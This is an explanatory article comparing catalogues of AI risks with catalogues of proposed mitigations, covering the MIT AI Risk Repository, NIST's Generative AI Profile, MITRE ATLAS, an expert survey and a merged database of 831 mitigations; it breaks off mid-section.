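# Matching catalogues of AI risks with catalogues of mitigations

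## What a risk catalogue and a mitigation catalogue contain

A catalogue of AI risks is a database of harms that AI could cause, gathered from many published documents. A catalogue of AI mitigations collects the actions that such documents propose against those harms. Researchers have built large risk catalogues since 2024 and large mitigation catalogues since 2025, because governments, companies and academics had each been making their own lists, with different contents and terms. Matching the two catalogues means recording which risks each mitigation addresses. A regulator could then look up a risk and see which mitigations people have proposed for it, or find that nobody has proposed any.

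A risk is the possibility that developing, deploying or using AI leads to harm. A mitigation is any action intended to make a risk less likely or less harmful. Authors also call it a "control", "safeguard" or "measure". The definition depends on purpose, so a filter that blocks nothing is still a mitigation if someone proposed it to reduce a risk.

There is little agreement on what "risk" means. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, read 65 documents that classify AI risks and found that only eight defined the term. Their definition, taken from the Society for Risk Analysis, is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" that comes with developing or deploying AI. They also argued that without a common list, a company is more likely to publish a mitigation plan that skips whole classes of risk, and an auditor has no good way to see what is missing.

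### From documents to a database of risks

A team at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, maintains the MIT AI Risk Repository with colleagues at the University of Queensland. The repository draws on other people's lists of AI risks. Researchers in the field call any document that contains such a list a framework, whether it is a journal article, a company report or a government paper.

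To find frameworks, Slattery and colleagues searched an academic database and several preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations forwards and backwards, and asked experts what they had missed. This produced 17,288 records, of which 43 met their criteria. They wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single sector, tool or category of risk. They also excluded documents not in English.

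In the next step, extraction, a team member copied every category and subcategory of risk from each framework into a spreadsheet, with the framework's own name and description for it and the page number. The team tried not to interpret the entries. If a framework has a heading "Privacy risks" and under it an item about leaking sensitive information, the heading and the item can each become an entry.

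The next step is coding, which means assigning each extracted passage to the categories of a taxonomy, a set of classes with written definitions. A person or a language model can do this. In the Repository, one human reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where that seemed useful. Many risks fit more than one category. For example, disinformation that someone generates with AI fits both misinformation and malicious use. The rule was to pick the single most relevant category, so each risk is counted once, but some categories look emptier than they are.

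Slattery and colleagues developed the taxonomy as they coded the risks. They began with a 2022 classification of language model risks, by a DeepMind team led by Laura Weidinger, which had six broad areas. They coded as many risks as they could against it, changed the categories to make room for the rest, and repeated the process until nearly everything fitted. The risks left over were mostly failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, and failures of governance, including races between developers. The Repository therefore has a whole domain that the original classification lacked. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that, with this method, the initial framework shapes how everything afterwards is coded.

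A separate causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system brings about each risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Of the coded risks, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. The taxonomy of domains matters more for mitigations because later catalogues use it as their list of risks.

### The seven risk domains

The Repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table gives one example subdomain from each domain. The shares come from the 2025 edition of the paper by Slattery and colleagues.

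| Risk domain | One of its subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | Exposure to toxic content | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy & security | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 7% | 49% |
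| Socioeconomic & environmental | Competitive dynamics | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 26% | 75% |

Most of the names are self-explanatory. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people trusting a system too much, such as by following a chatbot's advice in a medical emergency.

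In the 2025 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. On the Repository's website, the two numbers are swapped. If one dataset uses the paper's numbers and another uses the website's, matching them by number will put fraud in the same category as cyberattacks and weapons.

No framework covered all 24 subdomains. The most thorough covered 19, and the average was eight. This is the best argument for merging the frameworks, because anyone who relies on a typical one sees about a third of the subdomains.

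### What the counts count

The Repository has more than doubled since it opened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) dates the first version to August 2024, with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. Two further rounds brought the total to 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks by the spring of 2025. Nine more frameworks followed in December 2025, and by June 2026 the Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gave a total of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. The Initiative's *About Us* page still gives the older figures of "more than 1,600" risks from "more than 65" frameworks.

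These numbers count entries, and they count the same danger again each time another framework lists it. About 59% of the 65 documents discuss leaking or inferring private information, so that one danger accounts for dozens of entries. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 of the 1,612 entries during coding because they did not fit the definition of a risk, and placed 1,409 in a domain or subdomain.

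The count also depends on how finely each author divides risks into entries. Risks from several AI systems interacting make up 3% of all risks in the 2025 edition, though only 5% of the documents, about three of them, mention the subject. Competitive dynamics makes up 1% of risks and appears in 21% of documents. The interaction of AI systems is therefore better covered by number of entries, but competition between developers is far ahead by number of documents. I see no neutral way to choose between the two measures, so what "underexplored" means depends on which one is used.

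A category with few or no entries is a gap. The emptiest subdomain in the Repository is AI welfare and rights, which covers how people should treat AI systems that might be able to feel. It has under 1% of risks and 3% of documents. The subject may well be neglected, but the search rules excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a paper entirely about AI welfare would normally have been left out. A gap in a catalogue shows what is missing from the documents collected, and it takes further work to learn whether the subject is neglected more widely.

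### A catalogue of mitigations

Researchers build a mitigation catalogue in much the same way. They choose frameworks, extract each proposed action, and code it against a taxonomy. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) presents the first large merged catalogue, with 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks.

The mitigations vary in kind and scope. The examples on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page include watermarks for synthetic media, multi-factor authentication, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, emergency shutdown procedures and limits on the size of one shareholder's stake. Some are single technical measures, while others, such as an "enterprise risk management framework", could include dozens of the other entries.

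A risk catalogue groups entries by what goes wrong, while the 831-entry mitigation catalogue groups them by type of action (governance, technical, operational or disclosure). Knowing that an action is technical does not show which harm it prevents, so someone has to judge separately which risks each mitigation addresses. A link is a recorded judgement that a given mitigation addresses a given risk.

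Measuring a data centre's carbon footprint clearly links to environmental harm and little else. Whistleblower protection is much harder to place, because an employee might report a privacy breach, a rigged safety test or a stolen model. One coder could reasonably link it to all 24 subdomains and another to none, so their finished tables would look very different.

### Pairing the two

A set of links fits naturally in a table with risks as rows and mitigations as columns, where a mark means that somebody has recorded a link. Here is an invented example.

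| Risk | Strip personal data from training text | Filter the model's outputs | Check customers' identity | Have outsiders test the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals personal data that it memorised in training | × | × | | × |
| Fraudsters clone a relative's voice to ask for money | | × | × | |
| Developers cut safety work to beat a rival to market | | | | |

The links between risks and mitigations are many to many. Three mitigations address the chatbot's leak at different points: stripping the data removes the secret, testing finds the leak before release, and filtering catches it in the output. The output filter also addresses a second risk. The table therefore has four mitigations but five links, and adding up the mitigations for each risk counts the filter twice. Dropping the filter would weaken protection against both risks, which is easy to miss in a plain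 list of mitigations under each risk.

The third row is empty, possibly because nobody knows what to do about developers who cut corners. Or whoever chose the columns may have looked only at documents about what a single company can do to its own model, while the remedies for a race, such as a law that binds every competitor or an agreement between states, are in other kinds of documents. The coder may also have been strict. Outside testing does not slow a race, but a rule that forbids release until the tests are done might, and a more generous coder would have marked the last column.

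The full row is also misleading. A mark records only that somebody linked a mitigation to a risk. Stripping personal data from the training text gets the same mark whether it removes nearly all of that data or hardly any. Three marks may stand for three weak defences, or for three that all fail against the same attack.

Real tables rarely have a row for each risk. Pairing 1,700 risks with 831 mitigations would produce about 1.4 million cells, each needing a judgement. Using the 24 subdomains as rows reduces the number to about 20,000, which is one reason a shared list of subdomains is useful. The smaller table is less precise, however. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons covers both malware and biological weapons, so a screening rule for synthetic DNA orders would get a mark for the whole row even though it does nothing about malware.

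Some frameworks link their risks to mitigations. A report by Stanley and Lettie for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, draws its risks from 135 real incidents with chatbots and links them to mitigations from a review. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added this framework in December 2025. When a framework has no such links, the people who merge the frameworks have to infer them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its mitigation taxonomy is meant to let responses be "compared and matched to specific risks", and it wants its datasets as a whole to help people see where action is most needed. A complete table of matches could show which risks lack proposed mitigations, within the limits of its source documents and the habits of the people who coded them. Adding more matches would not show whether a mitigation reduces the risk it is listed against, because each match rests on somebody's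 proposal. In its guidance for AI assistants that use its website, the Initiative asks them to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness".

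## Single frameworks that matched their own risks and measures, 2023 to mid-2025

Before anyone merged catalogues, each framework paired its own list of risks with its own list of mitigations. Some paired a mitigation with the harm it should prevent, and others with the cause of the harm, the technique an attacker uses, or the legal duty a company has to meet.

### Actions tagged with harms

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In July 2024 NIST adapted it to systems that generate text, images and other content. The adaptation, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is usually known by its subtitle, the Generative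 AI Profile.

The profile defines 12 risks, including confabulation (false content that a system presents confidently), leaks of personal data, environmental impacts, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It then lists suggested actions in tables. Each action has a code, a sentence or two of text, and tags for the risks it concerns. For example, action GV-1.3-007, the seventh under subcategory 1.3 of Govern, is to devise a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST's tags link this action to three risks, which are CBRN, information security and information integrity.

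The risk tags are quick to use but hard to check, because the tables give no reasons for them. Whistleblower protection (GV-2.1-005), for example, is tagged for CBRN and for dangerous, violent or hateful content, but not for data privacy. The action covers employees who report a breach of relevant laws, which surely include privacy law, but a reader cannot tell whether the tag was left out on purpose.

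The risk tags are also inconsistent. An action on acceptable use policies has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the 12 risks, and the CBRN tag appears in two wordings. A program that matched the tags by exact text would find risks that NIST never defined.

The Govern tables contain 39 actions up to subcategory 4.3. Of these, 13 have the CBRN tag, two have the confabulation tag and none has the environmental impacts tag. Govern deals with policy and the other functions have their own tables, so these counts don't show that NIST neglected a risk. NIST also built the actions mainly around four topics that its public working group took up: governance, content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

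NIST included only risks that already had empirical evidence, leaving out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. It had no such requirement for the actions.

### Mitigations listed beside causes

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who draft technical standards under the European Union's AI Act. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots, can do a broad range of tasks. The team put the catalogue in the public domain so that drafters could paste its text straight into a standard.

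Half of the catalogue consists of risk sources, meaning anything that could give rise to a risk, alone or in combination. The other half consists of mitigations. Every item has a type, a title and a description, but no field records which mitigation addresses which source. Readers have to infer that from the wording and from nearby items.

For example, one risk source is adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, such as a stop sign with a sticker that makes a self-driving car's software read it as a signal to accelerate. The next entry is a mitigation, adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs and train the model to respond to them correctly. The entry after that is another risk source, "robust overfitting in adversarial training", which means that the model becomes less resistant to new attacks when this training goes on too long.

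Adversarial training mitigates one risk but creates another. The same is true of robustness certificates, which are proofs that a model will withstand changes to its input up to a certain size. An attacker who knows that size can make a slightly larger change. A table with risks as rows and mitigations as columns can't represent this well, because adversarial training would have to be both a row and a column.

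Some descriptions explain in prose how a measure reduces a risk, which a tag does not. For example, the entry on restricting web access during training explains that a system without write access cannot overload other people's websites with requests or post harmful content before developers have trained it not to.

Gipiškis and colleagues also marked some mitigations as "experimental". The label means that published work often reports an effect, but that little is known about the drawbacks or the method is still at the research stage. This is a coarse grade, but it applies to the mitigation itself. They deliberately did not say when to use a mitigation, and mostly left out those that four international standards on AI and information security already describe. An ordinary security practice with no entry may therefore be covered in those standards.

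### Mitigations attached to attacks

MITRE, the non-profit that produced the chatbot incident report, also maintains ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques, which are ways of carrying out part of an attack, under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. The September 2025 version contains 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025).

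ATLAS links one mitigation, limiting how many queries a user can send to a model, to several techniques and gives a short reason for each. The limit slows an attacker who is refining a malicious input by trial and error, stops someone from running up the victim's computing bill with expensive requests, and hinders attackers who want to build a stand-in for the model from its answers. These reasons make the links easier to dispute than NIST's tags, because a sceptic can question, for example, whether the limit would hinder an attacker with a thousand accounts.

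ATLAS doesn't cover harm without an attacker. If a hiring system marks down women because of the data it learned from, nobody has used an attack technique against it. Its mitigations can also sound broader than they are. ATLAS has an entry for deepfake detection, which most catalogues would put under misinformation or fraud. But the description in MITRE ATLAS (2026) concerns user-provided data, especially in uses such as biometric identity checks, where a fake face might get an impostor through.

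In September 2025 MITRE began publishing a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, and the other grades are "demonstrated" and "realized". The mitigations have no such grade. For example, the record for requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions has a description, a category and a stage of the system's life at which the measure applies. It includes a warning that approvals take time and a suggestion to reserve the strictest checks for actions with serious consequences, but no estimate of how many attacks an approval step would stop.

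Links in ATLAS come from MITRE's staff and from outside contributors. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for work on a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 10 mitigations. MITRE now updates the database every month, so any copy included in a larger catalogue soon goes out of date.

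### One mitigation for several risks and laws

In 2025, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, published the Unified Control Framework. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes it as containing 50 risk scenarios and 42 mitigations. If every scenario has at least one mitigation, at least one mitigation must cover more than one scenario.

A single mitigation can also serve several laws. Suppose a company keeps a register of every AI system it runs. The register might satisfy similar clauses in two states' laws, and it might help with a dozen risk scenarios, since a company cannot test or switch off a system it has forgotten about. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a paper on governing AI in transport networks, describes work on corporate governance as having converged on a compact set of mitigations that an organisation can map to many frameworks, reusing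 the same evidence for each.

Eisenberg and colleagues checked their mapping against Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 state law that mostly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. This kind of check can show that the framework has a mitigation for each of the law's requirements. It provides little evidence about scenarios outside the law's subject, and none about whether adopting a mitigation reduces discrimination.

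Matching a risk to a mitigation does not ensure that anyone carries the mitigation out. Eisenberg and colleagues put independent verification outside the scope of their framework, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that a mitigation could match the right regulation even if nobody with the proper authority enforces it. The point is sound, though the paper has an interest in making it because it offers its own method as the remedy. *UGAF-ITS* adds that such frameworks assume one organisation with clear boundaries. In a transport network with many operators, one body may be responsible for a risk while another controls the mitigation.

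### A graph that connects risks, tests and mitigations

Because existing taxonomies did not work together, IBM researchers Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, gathered risks from several sources into one taxonomy and aligned them with governance frameworks. They sort risks by origin, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists as training data, inference (when the model processes a user's input), output, non-technical causes, and agents.

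Some risks are hard to sort by origin. A chatbot's leak of memorised data, for instance, begins in the training data but appears in the output. Whoever files the risk has to choose one origin, and the choice affects which mitigations seem relevant.

The team's other contribution is Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that store the material as a knowledge graph, which is a database of items and named relations between them. The graph can link a risk to a mitigation, a dataset, a benchmark that measures the risk, and the matching risk in another framework. A spreadsheet with one column of tags cannot easily hold all these links. The benchmarks are the most promising part because, in principle, a company could look up a risk, run the benchmark, apply the mitigation and run the benchmark again. The links are still judgements, including those that match a risk in one framework to a risk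 in another.

### What 76 experts expected to work

None of these frameworks records how well anyone expects a mitigation to work. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about this in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They collected mitigations from the literature, asked 15 people at a conference in June 2024 to rate an early list of 37, and cut the list to 27. They then approached 303 experts, of whom 76 completed the survey and another 29 started but did not finish it.

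The survey used four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias and discrimination. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each mitigation would effectively reduce each risk, across 108 mitigation-risk pairs. They could also answer that a mitigation was not feasible, meaning the science was not mature enough to carry it out robustly. Each expert also picked the ten mitigations they thought would work best in combination.

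Uuk and colleagues singled out eight mitigations that did well on both the ratings and the combinations. The second column gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed, across the four risks.

| Mitigation | Agreed that it would reduce the risk | Thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
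| Third-party audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 99% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% | 97% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 99% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% | 97% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |

Almost two thirds of the experts included third-party audits in their ten choices. In a sample of 76, each person accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The width of the ranges is more informative. Support for whistleblower protection hardly changes across risks, while support for filtering varies a lot.

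These answers conflict with NIST's tags. NIST linked whistleblower protection to two of its 12 risks, neither of them bias. Yet for each of the four risks, including bias, at least 66% of the surveyed experts agreed that whistleblower protection would reduce it. Neither result is obviously wrong. NIST presumably tagged the risks that seemed most relevant, whereas the experts were asked about every pair of measure and risk, which invited them to think of a connection.

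At least 91% of experts counted as thinking each of the 27 mitigations feasible, but this probably includes people who did not know, because only experts who chose "not feasible" counted against a mitigation. The mitigations most often called infeasible were identity checks on customers (9%), unlearning (removing a dangerous capability from a trained model, 8%), and safety cases (7%). Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and their comments were more pessimistic than the percentages. Some thought a model might recover what it had unlearned, and others thought nobody could yet forecast specific dangers before training a model.

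A more serious limit is that Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each mitigation, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. They acknowledge that the results may therefore overstate what the mitigations would do in practice. Several respondents also wanted concrete scenarios, because the survey grouped together threats that call for different defences, such as a state using AI to design a new pathogen and a small group retraining a public model.

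Only six of the 76 respondents (7.9%) came from industry, compared with 17.2% of the people approached. Only eight worked on critical infrastructure, so specialists in other areas gave most of the ratings for that risk. The paper's list of mitigations also gives safety cases and transparent governance structures identical descriptions, apparently by mistake. A safety case is normally a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which is different from telling a regulator how a company makes its decisions. If the respondents saw the same wording, their ratings of these two mitigations are hard to interpret.

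The survey dates from August 2024. A 2026 Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in repeated rounds, has since revisited what they expect mitigations to achieve.

### Why nobody could add the links together

The designs differ in what a link connects, who drew it and what stands behind it.

| Design | What the mitigation is attached to | Who drew the link | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
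| NIST | Harm, from a list of 12 risks | The agency, with a public working group | None for the actions |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Cause of harm | Mostly the reader | "Experimental" label on some mitigations |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | MITRE and outside contributors | Grade for the attack, none for the mitigation |
| Unified Control Framework | Risk scenario and legal duty | Three researchers at Credo AI | Check of the mapping against one law |
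| Bagehorn and colleagues | Risk, sorted by origin | IBM's researchers and their tools | Benchmarks in the same graph |
| Uuk and colleagues | Four harms from the EU's AI Act | 76 experts | Opinion, assuming good execution |

The survey, ATLAS and NIST each cover output filters differently. The survey includes them in "input and output filtering", which it rates against each of four harms. ATLAS includes them in a mitigation called guardrails, which also covers checking that an output has a safe format before other software uses it. NIST has an action on policies and mechanisms to stop a system from producing illegal content, and a filter would be one such mechanism. Counting these entries separately gives three mitigations. Merging them into one loses the format checks and requires deciding whether a filter that blocks sexual images also counts as a defence against malicious code.

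The risk categories do not match either. NIST's "information security" covers both the use of AI to attack other computers and attacks on the AI system itself. The MIT taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues puts these in separate subdomains, so someone has to reread each action with this tag before transferring the tag. Conversely, NIST separates CBRN weapons from cyberattacks, while the MIT taxonomy puts both in one subdomain. Converting the tags therefore means splitting some links by hand and making others less specific.

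Blanks are also hard to combine, because some of them are deliberate. NIST expects readers to use the actions in its earlier framework, and Gipiškis and colleagues expect them to know the international standards. Merging the two documents would therefore leave out some of the most established mitigations.

Agreement between catalogues is weaker than it looks, because their compilers read one another's work. The survey by Uuk and colleagues cites a 2023 expert survey by Schuett and colleagues for 15 of its 27 mitigations. A merged catalogue containing both surveys would list whistleblower protection twice, and the second entry would be there partly because of the first.

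## The first merged catalogue, with 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, 2025

In July 2025 the team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository merged 13 documents, several of which draw on one another, into a database of 831 mitigations. Saeri and colleagues released it as a draft for comment and published a paper with the same counts in December. They kept each mitigation's original wording where they could, and sorted the entries into their own taxonomy of four categories and 23 subcategories.

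### Choosing the documents

Saeri and colleagues used a rapid evidence scan, which is shorter and looser than the search behind the risk catalogue. They started from documents they knew from earlier reviews, followed the references, monitored social media posts by relevant authors and organisations, and screened the candidates informally. Another team could judge whether each of the 13 documents should have been included, but could not repeat the search to find what it missed. MITRE ATLAS is not among the 13.

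The list includes NIST's Generative AI Profile, the Unified Control Framework, the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues and the survey by Uuk and colleagues. It also includes an earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, in which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts to rate 50 practices for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

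The other eight documents vary in type. The International AI Safety Report 2025 is a scientific review by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio. Campos and colleagues adapted risk management from established high-risk industries, and Barrett and colleagues extended NIST's framework to general-purpose systems. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists practices that the few companies with the most capable models can choose from. The eight also include the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had seven specialists review six companies. The last two are an article by Casper and colleagues arguing against waiting for firm evidence before regulating, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed.

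The table's third column gives the team's judgement of whether each document specifies the risks its mitigations address. "Implicit" means that the risk appears only in the wording of a mitigation, as in "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities".

| Document | Mitigations extracted | Pairing with risks in the original |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 203 | Explicit |
| UK government | 170 | Implicit |
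| AI Safety Index | 87 | Explicit |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | 83 | Explicit |
| Barrett and colleagues | 80 | Explicit |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 | Implicit |
| Unified Control Framework | 42 | Explicit |
| Uuk and colleagues | 28 | Explicit |
| International AI Safety Report | 26 | None |
| Campos and colleagues | 20 | None |
| EU code of practice, third draft | 16 | Explicit |
| Casper and colleagues | 15 | None |
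| Senate Bill 1047 | 10 | None |

NIST and the UK government together supplied 373 entries, or 45% of the database. The five smallest contributions total 87, about a tenth. The database has 51 entries from Schuett and colleagues, who listed 50 practices, and 28 from Uuk and colleagues, who rated 27.

### Extracting the mitigations

Saeri and colleagues defined a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Read literally, this covers only actions that work, but the team recorded what the documents proposed without requiring evidence of an effect. The database includes practices from a UK government list in the same way as any others, even though the government warned that some of them might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

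A few entries barely fit even the looser reading. Two examples are "Scalable AI infrastructure", from the Unified Control Framework, and "sustain deployed system value", from Barrett and colleagues. A company could do both for purely commercial reasons, and neither description mentions a harm.

For each mitigation, the team recorded an identifier, a name and a description. It copied the name and description word for word where the document had them. If the name was missing, the team wrote one, and if the description was missing, it used an excerpt or left the description out.

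The team had planned to leave much of this work to Claude and ChatGPT models. They gave the models a document and a structured prompt asking for a list of its mitigations. Partway through, they found that the models sometimes missed mitigations, sometimes merged several into one, and occasionally invented some. Merged and invented mitigations are hard to spot in a finished list because they can look just like correct entries. The team then went back through the documents by hand to check that every listed mitigation appeared in them and that none had been left out.

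The models were more useful for classification. The team gave a model the draft taxonomy and one mitigation, and asked for the best category, a confidence score, a justification and any secondary categories. An author then read each proposal and accepted or changed it. Several authors cross-checked the results for consistency, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with one another or with the model. Those figures would help, because a reviewer who sees a plausible category with a justification may be more likely to choose that category than one who classifies the mitigation from scratch.

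The audit covered the mitigations and their categories, but the July page's list of sources still names the wrong co-authors for the Unified Control Framework and for the papers by Campos and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues. The December paper has the right names, so it is safer to cite.

### Building the taxonomy

The team began with the mitigations from four documents and tried grouping them in five ways: by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who carries out the mitigation or is affected by it, by the risk it addresses, and by whether it changes the model or people's behaviour. The first draft combined the system's life stages with the split between technical and human targets, because that combination fit the most entries.

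A grouping by risk would have matched mitigations to risks from the start. Saeri and colleagues say that the other structure accommodated more mitigations, but not how badly the grouping by risk did. It probably did worse because many mitigations, like whistleblower protection, could belong under almost any risk.

The team then classified all the extracted mitigations, looked at those that did not fit, changed the taxonomy to make room for them, and tested it on a new document. They did this three times, then classified all 831 mitigations with the final version, and 815 of them fit.

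Saeri and colleagues wanted categories that executives and policymakers could understand, and that grouped together actions taken by similar people at a similar stage. They also wanted the taxonomy to cover as many mitigations as possible, and conceded that this made it less coherent. The four categories overlap. For example, if a company hires outsiders to audit a model and publishes the result, the audit is an operational process and the publication is a form of transparency.

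Governance and oversight covers the structures and policies that keep people in control of decisions about AI. Examples are a committee that can veto a release, crisis simulations for leaders, and a rule to pause deployment if a test finds a specified capability.

Technical and security mitigations act on the model, its outputs or the computers around it. They include tracking copies of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), training a model on people's ratings of its answers, removing hazardous knowledge from it, and restricting the creation of deepfakes.

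The operational process category covers how an organisation tests, releases and monitors its systems. Examples include rewards for outsiders who report flaws, checks on how training data was collected, access only through the company's own interface, initial release to a few users, and safety drills.

Transparency and accountability mitigations give outsiders information or a way to act on it. Companies might publish model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model and its limits, or notify a government before a large training run. The category also includes legal protection for independent researchers and an appeals process for users.

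| Category | Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance & oversight (248) | Board structure & oversight | 35 | 8 |
| | Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| | Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 3 |
| | Whistleblower reporting & protection | 10 | 7 |
| | Safety decision frameworks | 31 | 11 |
| | Environmental impact management | 11 | 5 |
| | Societal impact assessment | 28 | 7 |
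| Technical & security (101) | Model & infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| | Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| | Model safety engineering | 38 | 7 |
| | Content safety controls | 22 | 6 |
| Operational process (295) | Testing & auditing | 127 | 12 |
| | Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| | Access management | 23 | 7 |
| | Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |
| | Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
| | Incident response & recovery | 30 | 9 |
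| Transparency & accountability (171) | System documentation | 37 | 10 |
| | Risk disclosure | 44 | 11 |
| | Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| | Governance disclosure | 24 | 9 |
| | Third-party system access | 19 | 7 |
| | User rights & recourse | 19 | 5 |
| Not classified | | 16 | 8 |

The subcategory counts for transparency and accountability add up to 173, two more than the total that Saeri and colleagues give for the category. The subcategory counts for the other three categories match their totals.

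Some of the 16 mitigations without a category are hard to fit into the taxonomy. Several describe an organisation's character, such as "company risk culture" and "safety-first culture", which no one can carry out as a single step. One is for national governments to set up AI governance institutes, but the taxonomy mostly covers what a developer can do. Another, from Barrett and colleagues, combines auditing, red-teaming and staged release, so it would belong in at least two subcategories. A few seem easy enough to place, such as Gipiškis and colleagues' proposal to train a model so that altering it for malicious use becomes too expensive, which looks like model safety engineering.

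### What the counts can show

Operational process is the largest category, with 295 entries or 36%. Testing and auditing (127) and risk management (125) together make up 30% of the whole database. The smallest subcategories are conflict of interest protections and staged deployment (eight entries each), model alignment (nine), whistleblower protection (ten) and environmental impact management (11). Saeri and colleagues write that each of these five is under 1% of the total, but only the two with eight entries are.

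As in the risk catalogue, the totals depend on how finely each author divides the material. Schuett and colleagues say in one short statement that a company should have a chief risk officer, while NIST lists a long series of detailed actions for recording where content came from. A subject can have many entries because one agency covered it in detail.

The number of documents that include a category is less sensitive to this. Whistleblower protection has ten entries and data governance has 57, but each appears in seven documents, so by that count whistleblower protection is no more neglected. However, with only 13 documents, each one is nearly 8% of the sample, and they are not independent, since the two expert surveys overlap.

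The counts in small subcategories also depend on a few borderline coding decisions. The taxonomy lists background checks on key staff as an example of conflict of interest protection and background security checks as an example of infrastructure security. Schuett and colleagues include a single statement that companies should check the backgrounds of directors, senior executives and key employees. It could reasonably be coded under either subcategory, and in a subcategory of eight entries, moving one changes the total by an eighth. Saeri and colleagues say that where they drew the boundaries affects the frequencies.

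The July draft singled out the nine entries on model alignment, meaning methods for making a system follow human values and intentions. It called such actions fundamentally important for catastrophic risks and said the documents rarely mentioned them. The December paper simply lists alignment among the uncommon subcategories and says further work should find out whether these are neglected or only seldom mentioned.

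The December wording is better supported. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers are used to train it, is a field of research, but a policy document can cover it in one line. The scan was for broad lists of mitigations, so technical papers about one method would not normally qualify. That may also explain why the technical and security category has only 12% of the entries.

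Saeri and colleagues also excluded documents not in English and mitigations for particular sectors or uses. Most of their sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU. The documents mostly concern companies that build or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, with less attention to regulators, buyers and people affected by someone else's AI system. Saeri and colleagues suggest studying how the actions of these groups reinforce or undermine one another, which a list of separate entries cannot show.

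The counts are reasonable evidence of what 13 prominent English-language documents proposed between 2023 and 2025. All 13 propose something under risk management, but only three propose protections against conflicts of interest. As Saeri and colleagues say, the counts don't show how many companies have adopted a mitigation or how important it is. The database is public, so anyone can repeat the count without the NIST document, or any other, and see which subcategories shrink.

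### One name for different actions

While sorting the entries, Saeri and colleagues also found that documents use the terms "risk management" and "red teaming" inconsistently. The same term can refer to different responsible actors, actions and mechanisms of action (how a mitigation is supposed to change the chain of events that leads to harm).

The team compared how four of its sources define risk management or its parts:

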